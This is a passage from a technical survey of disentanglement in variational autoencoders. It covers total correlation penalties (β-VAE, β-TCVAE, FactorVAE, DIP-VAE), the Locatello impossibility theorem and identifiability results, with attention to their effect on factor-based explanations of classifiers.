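The gap is visible in generated pictures. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) trained models on 2D Shapes, also known as dSprites, a dataset of 737,280 black-and-white images. Each image shows one heart, oval or square, and the dataset covers every combination of shape, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis. When they drew codes from the prior of a β-VAE and decoded them, some of the pictures contained two separate shapes. Dependence between the generative factors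 cannot be the cause, because the dataset contains every combination equally often.

### The three parts of the KL term

The penalties are easiest to compare once the KL term of the VAE's objective has been split into three parts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, do this by adding and subtracting log q(z) and Σ_i log q(z_i) inside the divergence. Since the prior factorises, this gives

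log [q(z | x) / p(z)] = log [q(z | x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / Π_i q(z_i)] + Σ_i log [q(z_i) / p(z_i)].

Averaging both sides over the images and their sampled codes turns each logarithm into a divergence:

E_x[KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ_i KL(q(z_i) ‖ p(z_i)).

- I(x; z) is the mutual information between an image and its code, or how much the code reveals about which image produced it.
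- TC(z) is the total correlation, the divergence between the joint distribution of the encoded factors and the product of their separate distributions. It is zero exactly when the factors are independent.
- The last sum measures how far each factor, taken alone, departs from its prior.

For two factors, the total correlation is simply their mutual information, the quantity that separate influence scores count twice. If both are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the quadratic terms in the two log-densities cancel on average, which leaves

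TC = −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

A correlation of 0.8 gives −½ ln 0.36, or about 0.51 nats. A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.05 nats, and one of 0.95 gives 1.16.

Three or more factors can be independent in every pair without being jointly independent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement*, give an example with three binary factors and the four equally likely codes 001, 010, 100 and 111. Any two of the factors are independent, so their mutual information is zero, but together they determine the third. The total correlation is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

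A small calculation shows how dependence between factors affects the KL term. Suppose an encoder with two factors adds noise of variance 0.1 to each, and its means vary across the images as Gaussians with variance 0.9. Each factor then has a total variance of 1 and matches its prior. The table compares independent means with means whose covariance is 0.8, which gives the sampled codes a correlation of 0.8.

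| Part of the KL term, in nats | Independent factors | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the image | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| Total correlation | 0 | 0.51 |
| Mismatch with the prior | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The sums are equal because the prior and the encoder's noise are both independent across factors, which makes the KL term a sum of one penalty per factor. For the same total penalty, the correlated factors give the decoder 0.51 nats less information about the image, because they store some of the same information twice. An ordinary VAE therefore discourages dependence only indirectly, by penalizing redundant storage.

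### Weighting the whole KL term

Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in 2017. It multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1:

E_q(z|x)[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The rest of the procedure stays the same, so the method needs no extra network and no estimate of q(z). According to Kumar and colleagues, the original experiments used β values from 4 to 250, depending on the dataset. With β = 4, both codes in the table would incur a penalty of 9.2 nats instead of 2.3. The penalty increases for storing any information, not just for storing it twice. An encoding with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, which incurs a penalty of 3.8 nats in a plain VAE, must now improve the reconstruction by more than 15 nats to be worthwhile.

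*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess et al., 2018) illustrates the effect with pictures of a single blurred dot that varies only in horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE spread the two coordinates over four latent factors, and in places a tiny change in one factor made the dot jump. With β = 150, the model used two factors, and small changes in either one moved the dot smoothly.

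There are competing explanations of why this works. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the total correlation inside the KL term, and Burgess and colleagues to limited capacity. In the latter account, noisy encodings overlap, so the decoder sometimes confuses one image with another, and this harms reconstruction least when similar images have neighbouring codes. Burgess and colleagues also hypothesise that the factors align with properties such as position and size because these properties contribute different amounts to the reconstruction, so the encoder should store them with different precision. Because the encoder's noise is independent across factors, it can do this only by encoding each property in a separate factor.

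Mathieu and colleagues are more sceptical. They prove that with Gaussian priors and encoders, training a β-VAE is equivalent, apart from a rescaling of the codes, to training a plain VAE with a bonus for noisy encodings. For the usual encoder, the bonus is (β − 1) Σ_i ln σ_i(x), which does not directly require the factors to be independent. On this account, β mainly controls how much the encodings of different images overlap, and a high value can make them overlap too much.

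### Penalising total correlation alone

If total correlation is the useful part of the KL term, a method can raise its weight and leave the other two parts alone. Chen and colleagues do this in the β-TCVAE, which maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − I(x; z) − β TC(z) − Σ_i KL(q(z_i) ‖ p(z_i)).

FactorVAE, by Kim and Mnih, subtracts γ TC(z) from the ordinary ELBO. The ELBO already penalizes total correlation with weight 1, so this objective is identical to β-TCVAE's when β = 1 + γ. In the table's example, β = 6 would add 5 × 0.51, or about 2.6 nats, to the loss for the correlated code and nothing for the independent one. The two methods differ only in how they estimate the total correlation.

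Total correlation is difficult to estimate because q(z) averages the encodings of every image. For 2D Shapes, computing q(z) exactly for a single code would take 737,280 density evaluations. Estimating it from a small random batch is inaccurate because a code sampled from one image usually has a high density under that image's encoding and almost none under the others. If the batch doesn't include the source image, the estimate of q(z) is far too low. Kim and Mnih obtained negative total correlations with a simple batch estimate, even with 10,000 images per batch, although total correlation is a divergence and can't be negative.

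Chen and colleagues keep the source image in the batch. For a dataset of N images and a batch of M, they use

log q(z) ≈ log [ (1/(NM)) Σ_m q(z | x_m) ],

where the sum runs over the batch. They estimate each log q(z_i) in the same way and take the difference between log q(z) and the sum of the separate terms. The method needs no extra network and no extra settings, but the estimate of log q(z) is on average too low.

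FactorVAE avoids computing densities. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell real codes from codes with their factors shuffled:

1. Encode a batch of images and sample one code for each. These codes are draws from q(z).
2. Encode another batch and shuffle each factor separately across it, so that a code might combine the colour of one image with the shape of another. If the batch is large enough, the shuffled codes are close to draws from Π_i q(z_i).
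3. Train the discriminator to output D(z), the probability that a code is unshuffled.
4. Average log [D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over the unshuffled codes to estimate the total correlation, and update the VAE to reduce it along with its usual loss.

The formula in the last step works because, for the best possible discriminator, D(z) / (1 − D(z)) equals q(z) / Π_i q(z_i). In the dataset that contains only red circles and blue squares, a red circle has probability ½ among the real codes and ¼ among the shuffled ones, since shuffling also produces red squares and blue circles. The best discriminator therefore gives a red circle a ⅔ probability of being real. The ratio D(z) / (1 − D(z)) is then 2, and its logarithm gives the correct total correlation of 0.69 nats.

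Kim and Mnih found that their discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and fell further with a higher γ, so the estimate was adequate for training but not for reporting as a measurement. They found training stable with batches of 64 images. Chen and colleagues, however, found that FactorVAE scored below the β-VAE when they used fully connected networks on 2D Shapes.

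Chen and colleagues also tested whether total correlation is the term that matters for disentanglement. They trained models with a range of β on 2D Shapes and synthetic faces, using 40 random initialisations for each value. For the β-TCVAE, lower average total correlation was associated with a clearly higher mutual information gap, a disentanglement score they had introduced. The relationship was weaker for the β-VAE. Removing the penalty on I(x; z) made no significant difference. This is good evidence that penalising total correlation helps on these datasets, but their generative factors are independent by construction, which is the most favourable case for the penalty. Even there, results varied with the initialisation, and about half of the β-TCVAE runs could still score poorly.

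An encoder can also achieve low total correlation by outputting the prior for every image, which makes the factors independent but uninformative. Kim and Mnih therefore call low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient" and compare models at equal reconstruction error. Do and Tran (2019) similarly note in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* that when independence is measured by mutual information, a pair of pure-noise factors scores better than a pair of informative ones.

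Independence also does not ensure that the factors match the prior. Kim and Mnih found that the individual distributions of FactorVAE's factors differed clearly from standard Gaussians. When they replaced the penalty with one that pulled q(z) towards the prior, disentanglement scores fell somewhat. Even if the encoded factors were independent, information flow computed on draws from the prior would therefore weight factor values by frequencies that differ from those in the data. The shuffled codes would be a better source because each factor keeps the values it takes in the data.

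### Matching covariances

Kumar and colleagues chose a cheaper test of dependence for DIP-VAE, whose name stands for "disentangled inferred prior". They compare the covariance matrix of the encoded data with the identity matrix, which is the covariance of the usual prior. With μ(x) for the encoder's means and Σ(x) for the covariance of its noise, the covariance of the codes is

Cov[z] = E_x[Σ(x)] + Cov_x[μ(x)].

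The encoder's noise is independent across factors, so any covariance between two different factors must come from the means. DIP-VAE maximises the ELBO minus the penalty

λ_od Σ_i≠j C_ij² + λ_d Σ_i (C_ii − 1)².

In DIP-VAE-I, C is the covariance matrix of the encoder's means, and in DIP-VAE-II it is that of the sampled codes. The first sum pushes the covariances between factors towards zero. Alone, it would also push the encoder to shrink its means, since smaller means have smaller covariances. The second sum counteracts this. Estimating C requires only an ordinary batch, not a discriminator or a density estimate.

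DIP-VAE-I keeps the means of every factor spread out, so a model with more latent factors than it needs may split one property over several of them. DIP-VAE-II instead lets a factor reach a variance of 1 through noise alone, so unused factors can stay empty. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a large-scale comparison of these methods, describes DIP-VAE as related to the total correlation penalty but aimed at the prior.

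Zero covariance implies independence when the codes are jointly Gaussian, but encoded data need not be. Let z_1 be a standard Gaussian and let z_2 = z_1² − 1. Both have mean 0, and their covariance is

E[z_1 z_2] = E[z_1³] − E[z_1] = 0.

Yet z_1 determines z_2 completely, so their total correlation is infinite. Dividing z_2 by √2 gives it a variance of 1, which makes DIP-VAE's penalty zero. All the codes lie on a parabola, so setting z_1 to 0 while leaving z_2 at a high value produces a code unlike any in the data. The penalty would also fail to detect the dependence among the three binary factors above, because every pair has zero covariance.

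Kumar and colleagues note that a penalty can include higher moments. The third-order moments of a Gaussian prior with mean 0 are all zero, but in the parabola example

E[z_1² z_2] = E[z_1⁴] − E[z_1²] = 3 − 1 = 2.

For 2D Shapes, but not for photographs of faces, DIP-VAE-II also included a third-moment penalty. This penalty would detect the dependence in both examples, but dependence can also appear only in higher moments. Total correlation captures dependence of any order, which is the main reason to use it despite the difficulty of estimating it.

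### Later uses and revisions

Two papers from 2024 extend total correlation penalties to other kinds of model. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) uses FactorVAE's shuffling and discriminator with discrete factors, each selecting one entry from a learned list. Wang and Yao (2024), in *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, apply the same technique to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. The training objective of their model, TC-GAN, also rewards mutual information between the codes and the generated images.

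Kumar and colleagues' SAP score measures how much better the best latent factor predicts each generative factor than the second-best does. On 2D Shapes, Wang and Yao report SAP scores of 0.48 for TC-GAN, 0.22 for β-TCVAE, 0.21 for FactorVAE and 0.11 for a plain VAE. The comparison probably understates FactorVAE, because Wang and Yao gave its penalty a weight of 6.4, while Kim and Mnih got their best results on the same data with weights of 35 to 40. TC-GAN penalises dependence between codes recovered from generated images, so a low penalty does not show that the codes of real images are independent.

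Li and colleagues (2025) improve the estimate of q(z). In a dataset of N images, a code's source image makes up only 1/N of the data, and the rest of its batch of M images has to represent all the others. They therefore give the source image a weight of 1/N and each of the other M − 1 images in the batch a weight of (N − 1)/(N(M − 1)). With 10,000 images and a batch of 100, these weights are 0.0001 and about 0.0101, and the weights of the whole batch add up to 1. This estimate is unbiased, unlike the one that β-TCVAE uses. It also has a lower variance than an unbiased alternative that Chen and colleagues proposed. Li and colleagues also relax the penalty to require independence only between groups of factors.

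*Disentangling Granularity* (2025) starts from the β-TCVAE objective and breaks the total correlation into smaller parts over several rounds. A standard identity shows why this is possible. For four factors,

TC(z_1, z_2, z_3, z_4) = TC(z_1, z_2) + TC(z_3, z_4) + I(z_1, z_2; z_3, z_4),

so dependence within pairs and dependence between pairs can be treated separately. *Disentangling Granularity* concentrates on total correlation because the effect of the information term I(x; z) on disentanglement remains controversial.

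Mathieu and colleagues object to adding an independence penalty to the aggregate posterior. They argue that the desired structure belongs in the prior, where it also shapes what the decoder generates. Penalizing only the encoded data may make the encoder inconsistent with the decoder and with the process that produced the data. This is a serious concern for factor-wise explanations, which use the encoder to describe real images and the decoder to test changes to them.

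### What the penalties cost an explanation

Every penalty competes with reconstruction, but some cost more than others. Kumar and colleagues measured both reconstruction error and SAP score on 2D Shapes:

| Model | Reconstruction error per pixel | SAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.0017 | 0.04 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.0032 | 0.08 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 0.0113 | 0.55 |
| DIP-VAE-I, λ_od = 10 | 0.0018 | 0.19 |
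| DIP-VAE-II, λ_od = 5 | 0.0023 | 0.22 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ_od = 500 | 0.0079 | 0.53 |

Kumar and colleagues say that their objective has no conflict between disentanglement and fitting the data. The results support this for a moderate improvement in disentanglement, which DIP-VAE-I achieved with almost no increase in reconstruction error. But the DIP-VAE that came close to the β-VAE's best score had more than four times the reconstruction error of the plain VAE. With β = 60, the error was more than six times as large, and every generated shape was a hazy blob.

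Penalising total correlation alone gives a better trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction than raising β. At a reconstruction error of about 45 on 2D Shapes, Kim and Mnih's best FactorVAE setting averaged 0.82 on their disentanglement score, compared with 0.73 for the best β-VAE setting. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of rendered scenes with a single object, the best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error (3515 against 3570). However, the selected FactorVAE had the lowest estimated log-likelihood on the 2D Shapes data, at −51.9, compared with −46.1 for the selected β-VAE and −43.3 for a plain VAE.

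An average error does not reveal which properties have disappeared. Burgess and colleagues studied this with a simplified model that received the true generative factors of 2D Shapes and added a learned amount of noise to each. Its objective held the KL term close to a target capacity C:

E[log p(x | z)] − γ |KL − C|.

Burgess and colleagues raised the model's capacity, C, steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only position, divided equally between the two axes. Its reconstructions also had the right size at 7.3 nats, the right shape at 15.4, and the right orientation at 23.8. Position came first because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place matches the image very badly. They used these results to propose a β-VAE whose capacity grows during training, so that it can learn later factors without disturbing the earlier ones.

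This order depends on pixels and not on the classifier. Suppose a classifier separates upright shapes from tilted ones. A heavily penalised model might encode position and size but leave out orientation, the only property the classifier uses. No traversal could then change the orientation in a controlled way. The explanation would be that none of the factors matters, or that the classifier relies on a factor that happens to alter the blurred outline. Either explanation could be accurate about the generated pictures but wrong about how the classifier treats real ones.

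Photographs show a milder form of the same loss. Kumar and colleagues tested how well the codes of celebrity portraits predicted labelled attributes. For each attribute, they took the difference between the average codes of faces with and without it, and classified new faces by their position along that direction. Accuracy for wavy hair fell from 70.2% with a plain VAE to 63.7% with β = 8, and for sex from 83.9% to 80.5%. For hats it stayed at 95.8%. DIP-VAE-I did slightly better than the plain VAE on all three. Because the test uses only one direction, some of the information that seems lost may still be in the code but harder to read. Similarly, on pictures of chairs, Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE found factors for the material and for the rotation of swivel legs that earlier work with the β-VAE had not. They suggest that capturing such subtle properties requires a code with more information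 about the image, and that the β-VAE penalises this information more heavily.

A disentanglement score may not reveal that a model has lost a factor. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that encoded position and size but ignored orientation, and still got 100% on the metric introduced with the β-VAE, in a test that excluded shape. The classifier used to compute that metric can identify one missing factor by elimination if the model encodes all the others.

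A direct check is to run the classifier on each image and on its reconstruction. If the outputs often differ, the code lacks something that the classifier uses, and no analysis of the factors can recover it. The check is just as necessary for explanation methods that include a disentanglement penalty, such as DiVE, which explains classifiers through altered images. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' influence term offers some protection because it increases their objective when a factor changes the classifier's output, even if that factor affects few pixels. But the term is computed on generated images, so it does not guarantee that the encoder captures the same detail in real ones.

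## Are independent factors the ones that generated the data?

A model can learn perfectly independent factors that are not the ones that generated the data, and this changes the influence scores. Take again the code that mixes two independent standard Gaussian factors, hue c and elongation s, by turning them 45 degrees:

z_1 = (c + s)/√2 and z_2 = (c − s)/√2.

Suppose a classifier outputs "red" whenever c is positive. Hue then has 1 bit of mutual information with the output, and elongation has 0. A decoder that takes z_1 and z_2 and first computes c = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and s = (z_1 − z_2)/√2 generates the same distribution of pictures, and the classifier gives them the same labels. z_1 and z_2 are also independent, but each has 0.28 bits of mutual information with the output.

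To derive this number, note that the classifier outputs "red" when z_1 + z_2 is positive. If z_1 = t, that happens when z_2 is greater than −t, which has probability Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Any continuous variable passed through its own cumulative distribution function becomes uniform, so Φ(z_1) is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The uncertainty that remains once z_1 is known is therefore the entropy of a biased coin, averaged over every possible bias p:

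H(Y | z_1) = ∫₀¹ [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] dp = ¼ + ¼ = ½ nat,

or 0.72 bits. Subtracting this from H(Y) = 1 bit leaves 0.28 bits, and by symmetry z_2 gets the same score. The two scores add up to 0.56 bits, and the other 0.44 bits come from the interaction between the factors. Information flow gives the same numbers because the factors are independent.

As the rotation increases from 0 to 90 degrees, the score of z_1 falls smoothly from 1 bit to 0. The first factor could therefore receive any score in this range while the classifier, the pictures and the independence of the factors stay the same.

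### The impossibility theorem

Gaussians are a special case because they look the same from every angle. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem is general. Let z have at least two factors and any density that factorises, p(z) = Π_i p(z_i). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that

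- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- ∂f_i/∂z_j is nonzero almost everywhere for every i and j, so changing any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones.

Their proof constructs f in four steps.

1. Replace each factor's value with its quantile, the proportion of values that lie below it. Every factor is now uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each quantile with the value that has the same quantile in a standard Gaussian. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians.
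3. Multiply the factors by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. They remain independent standard Gaussians, but each is now a mixture of all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which returns each factor to its original distribution.

Locatello and colleagues produce infinitely many suitable matrices by setting A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1, and varying a single number in v.

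Suppose hue and elongation are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The construction produces new factors that are also independent and uniform, whereas a plain rotation would turn the square range into a diamond and make the new factors dependent. An object with hue 0.9 and elongation 0.5 has the Gaussian values 1.28 and 0. Rotating these by 45 degrees makes both 0.91, which corresponds to the quantile 0.82. If only the hue changes, from 0.9 to 0.5, both new factors move from 0.82 to 0.5.

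Suppose a method recovers the true factors perfectly from one dataset. The same dataset could have come from a process whose true factors were mixtures of those factors. A method that uses only the data must return the same factors in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from signals that mix them. Independence is enough to recover the sources, up to order and scale, if the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, but not if the mixing can be any nonlinear function. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this earlier result and describe the explicit construction of completely mixed factors as their main addition.

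A method may still recover the true factors in practice, because the theorem covers only methods that must work for every possible generative process, and real processes may have more structure. Locatello and colleagues conclude that recovering the factors requires assumptions about both the model and the data, so that the model tends to learn solutions that match the process.

### What the classifier's output can settle

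O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' influence term removes part of the ambiguity, because it can separate the factors the classifier uses from those the classifier ignores. With one factor in z_R and one in z_S, z_R scores 1 bit under the original code and 0.28 bits under the turned code, so the term favours the original.

It does not determine how to arrange several relevant factors within z_R. Consider a linear decoder with Gaussian factors,

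x = W_R z_R + W_S z_S + noise,

where the columns of W_R can have any length. Take any orthogonal matrix Q, and replace z_R with Q z_R and W_R with W_R Qᵀ. The new factors are still independent standard Gaussians. Since W_R QᵀQ z_R = W_R z_R, the decoder generates the same inputs, so the data term D stays the same if it depends only on their distribution. Q is invertible, so Q z_R contains the same information as z_R, and I(z_R; Y) stays the same too. The whole objective is therefore unchanged.

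O'Shaughnessy and colleagues fixed the lengths of the columns in their linear analysis. This does not remove the ambiguity if the columns of W_R are perpendicular, because a rotation leaves them perpendicular and equally long. The argument also extends to nonlinear decoders, since the function f in the impossibility theorem is invertible and could act on z_R alone.

Suppose a classifier has four classes, one for each combination of the signs of c and s, so its output carries 2 bits. With c and s as the factors, each factor scores 1 bit, and an explanation would correctly attribute one of the classifier's two distinctions to each factor. With the turned factors, an integral like the one above gives 0.78 bits for each. The joint influence is 2 bits in both cases, so the objective does not favour either code.

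The explanation of the classifier for 3s and 8s had only one factor in z_R, so this problem did not arise. The explanation of the clothes classifier had two, and the influence term alone could not determine how to divide their joint influence between them. Rotating the factors in z_S matters less, because none of them should affect the output.

### What happened across 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to compare six methods: β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, the variant with growing capacity that Burgess and colleagues proposed. They used six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each strength. A seed determines the initial weights and the other random events in training. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent factors.

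The seven datasets were 2D Shapes, three versions of it (with random colours, noise or backgrounds), 3D Shapes, a set of car pictures and a set of toy pictures. All had recorded generative factors. Locatello and colleagues computed six disentanglement scores for every model.

On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores. The method and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. The ranges of scores for the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently the best. A lucky run with a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

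Some of this variation comes from the scores themselves. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the same team's longer version of the study, shows two models whose traversals look about equally well disentangled. One got 0.66 on the mutual information gap and the other 0.33, but the DCI score ranked them in the opposite order. The team also chose the penalty strengths in advance, so a method might have done better with different ones.

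The seed would matter less if users could recognise a good run. Locatello and colleagues checked whether reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO or the estimated total correlation could identify well-disentangled models without labels. They found some correlations with the disentanglement scores but no consistent pattern.

They also tested whether good settings transfer between datasets. They chose the best method and penalty strength using one dataset, one score and one seed. They then compared the result for another seed with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well as the random model. The longer study covers more than 14,000 models and adds an eighth dataset, photographs of a robotic arm.

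| Where the chosen settings were tested | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% | 52.7% |

The last two rows apply to a user whose data have no recorded factors, and there the chosen settings do little better than chance. Neither study measured influence scores. But if two seeds lead to differently mixed factors, two users who explain the same classifier with the same method can get different explanations, and they have no reliable way to tell which is closer to the generative factors.

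### Sampled codes and mean codes

The penalties did make the sampled codes more independent, which is what most of them directly target. Locatello and colleagues encoded 10,000 images with each model, fitted a Gaussian to the codes and computed its total correlation. As the penalty became stronger, total correlation generally fell for the codes that the encoder samples but generally rose for the encoder's means.

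The encoder's noise can hide dependence between the means. Suppose two factors have means with variance 0.2 and covariance 0.18, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.8 to each. The correlation is 0.9 between the means but only 0.18 between the sampled codes. The total correlation is 0.83 nats for the means and 0.02 for the samples, so a penalty on the samples would detect almost none of the dependence between the means.

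DIP-VAE-I was the main exception, as expected, because it directly penalises the covariance of the means. According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, DIP-VAE-II also produced nearly uncorrelated means on some datasets, including 3D Shapes, but not on 2D Shapes or the photographs of the robotic arm. These measurements use only means and covariances, so a low value does not prove independence.

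Users normally take the means as an image's code, so an explanation that computes influence scores from the means of real images may be using strongly dependent factors even when training has made the sampled codes independent.

### Why VAEs prefer some directions

The impossibility theorem treats codes as equivalent if they produce the same data. Mathieu and colleagues accept the theorem but object to the conclusion drawn from it, because a VAE's training objective may still score one of these codes higher than the others. The encoder adds noise to each code, so nearby codes must decode to similar images, and simple, smooth codes therefore score better than convoluted ones.

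They make an exception for rotations. They prove that rotating the codes leaves the β-VAE objective unchanged if the prior is a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and the encoder's noise can have any covariance. But an ordinary encoder's noise is independent across factors, so q(z | x) has a diagonal covariance matrix, which can break the symmetry.

Suppose a picture determines hue with variance 0.1 and elongation with variance 0.5, and the two errors are uncorrelated. An encoder with independent noise can represent this exactly. In the turned code, each factor has variance 0.3 and the errors have covariance −0.2, which the encoder cannot represent. Its best approximation gives each factor variance 1/6, and the ELBO falls below its best possible value by

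½ ln 1.8 ≈ 0.29 nats per picture.

Training therefore favours hue and elongation. If both had variance 0.1, the errors in the turned code would also be uncorrelated and the turn would carry no penalty. The preference depends on the properties affecting the image by different amounts, as Burgess and colleagues had suggested.

Rolinek and colleagues connected diagonal noise to the shape of the decoder in 2019, using an approximation. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives an exact version. For a linear decoder x = Dz + noise, where the noise has variance σ², the inverse of the ideal encoder's covariance matrix is

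I + DᵀD/σ².

This matrix is diagonal only if the columns of D are perpendicular, which means the factors change the image in perpendicular directions. If the columns also have different lengths, the best code is unique except for the order and signs of its factors.

However, the generative factors need not have perpendicular effects. Suppose an image has two pixel values, and raising hue by 1 changes them by (1, 0), while raising elongation by 1 changes them by (0.6, 0.8). These effects are equally strong but not perpendicular. The combinations (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2 do have perpendicular effects, so training the VAE would favour the turned code from the start of this section. The colour classifier would then have two factors with 0.28 bits each.

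Allen treats the perpendicular directions as the true factors, so he does not count this as a failure. He reasons that no amount of data could reveal which coordinates the original process used. His definition is reasonable for describing a data distribution, but someone who drew the pictures with separate controls for hue and elongation would find the explanation misleading.

A nonlinear decoder meets Allen's definition of disentanglement exactly when the factors have perpendicular effects at every point and the strength of each factor's effect does not depend on the values of the others. He proves that if the true process and the learned decoder both meet these conditions and generate the same distribution, the learned factors match the true ones up to order and sign. The proof also assumes a technical condition that excludes ties between directions.

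The second condition is hard for images to meet. Moving a large shape changes more pixels than moving a small one, so the effect of position depends on size. Diagonal noise also encourages the two conditions only on average over the codes the encoder samples, and it encourages the second only approximately. Allen suggests that this may be why disentanglement is inconsistent between training runs.

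Experiments support the importance of diagonal noise. Allen trained VAEs on 2D Shapes and found that disentanglement broadly increased with β when the noise was diagonal but showed no clear trend when the noise could have any covariance. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* replaces the diagonal encoder of a β-VAE with a more flexible one, based on an invertible network, and keeps the rest of the model the same. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten seeds.

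| Dataset | Score | Diagonal encoder | Flexible encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Shapes | DCI | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| | Mutual information gap | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| | Kim and Mnih's score | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| 3D Shapes | DCI | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| | Mutual information gap | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| | Kim and Mnih's score | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.08 |

The flexible encoder scored lower on every measure of disentanglement, although the difference in Kim and Mnih's score on 2D Shapes is small compared with the variation between seeds. This encoder can match the prior more closely, so it should have scored higher if independence were the source of disentanglement.

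Mathieu and colleagues also break the symmetry, by changing the prior. On 2D Shapes, a Gaussian prior with a different variance for each factor improved disentanglement at the same reconstruction error, and learning the variances helped further. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian also helped, but less when the tails were very heavy. With the usual prior, they saw no improvement from raising β. They caution that a direction preferred for these reasons is not necessarily a true factor.

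A user can check part of the assumption by computing the trained decoder's derivatives, which show whether its factors have perpendicular effects of different strengths. But nobody can run this check on the process that produced the photographs unless its factors are already known.

### Assuming perpendicular effects

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* makes perpendicular effects part of the definition of a factor and no longer requires independence. It observes that normalizing flows, generative models with exactly invertible decoders, are also under pressure to make their factors independent but do not generally disentangle them. Its result requires two main assumptions:

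- The factors change the image in perpendicular directions at every point. In addition, any interaction between directions must already be visible when the factors vary one at a time.
- Every combination of factor values is possible, even if some are rare.

Under these assumptions, a model that fits the data recovers the factors up to their order and a rescaling of each one. If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the first assumption is enough.

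The paper explains the second assumption with the example of a ball on a rectangular field. The ball's position can be described by length and width, or by distance and angle from a fixed point. In both descriptions, the two factors have perpendicular effects. But the largest distances occur only at the angles that point towards the corners, so every combination is possible only with length and width. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, the same rule would favour distance and angle. The "true" factors therefore depend partly on which data are possible.

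The experiments tested whether normalizing flows could recover three, six or nine known factors. Across 720 models, those with a penalty for non-perpendicular effects recovered the factors much better than those without, often almost perfectly. Models with dependent factors did about as well as those with independent ones. All the models fitted the data equally well, so the improvement came from the penalty. But the generated data satisfied both assumptions by design, so these results confirm the theorem but don't show that photographs satisfy its assumptions.

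Allen's result is also in some tension with an earlier proof, which Allen cites, by Buchholz and colleagues that perpendicular effects alone do not make nonlinear factors identifiable. If both results are correct, the difference must come from the extra condition on interactions, which is much harder to interpret than perpendicularity.

Both main assumptions are hard to check on real data. Perpendicularity depends on how the image is stored, because changing the contrast or giving some pixels more weight can change the angle between two effects. To check the second assumption, a user can look for empty regions in the learned codes, but those codes may not be the true factors. A modest dataset may also lack some combinations of factor values by chance, since ten factors have 1,024 combinations even if each is only split into high and low.

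### Assuming that factors act on different pixels

Another approach identifies each factor by the parts of the image it changes. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) take this approach in *Mechanistic Independence* and do not require the factors to be statistically independent. A factor can consist of several numbers, such as the position, shape and colour of one object. The paper proposes several forms of independence between factors and proves a separate result for each. The table lists four of these forms and when each fails for pictures of scenes.

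| Requirement | When it fails |
|---|---|
| No pixel responds to more than one factor | Shadows, reflections, transparency or partly hidden objects |
| The picture is a sum of parts, one for each factor | Usually shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects; transparency is allowed only if colours add exactly and nothing bends the light |
| The pixels that respond to one factor may overlap with another's, but neither set contains the other | For example, an object is visible only through its reflection |
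| Mixing the factors always increases the number of responses of pixels to factors | If each factor is a single number, only when factors share more than half of their pixels |

The first requirement is the strictest and implies the second and fourth, as well as the third in its ordinary cases. Every result also requires that no factor can be split into parts that are independent in the same sense, and that the learned decoder meets the same requirement as the true process. Some results need further technical conditions.

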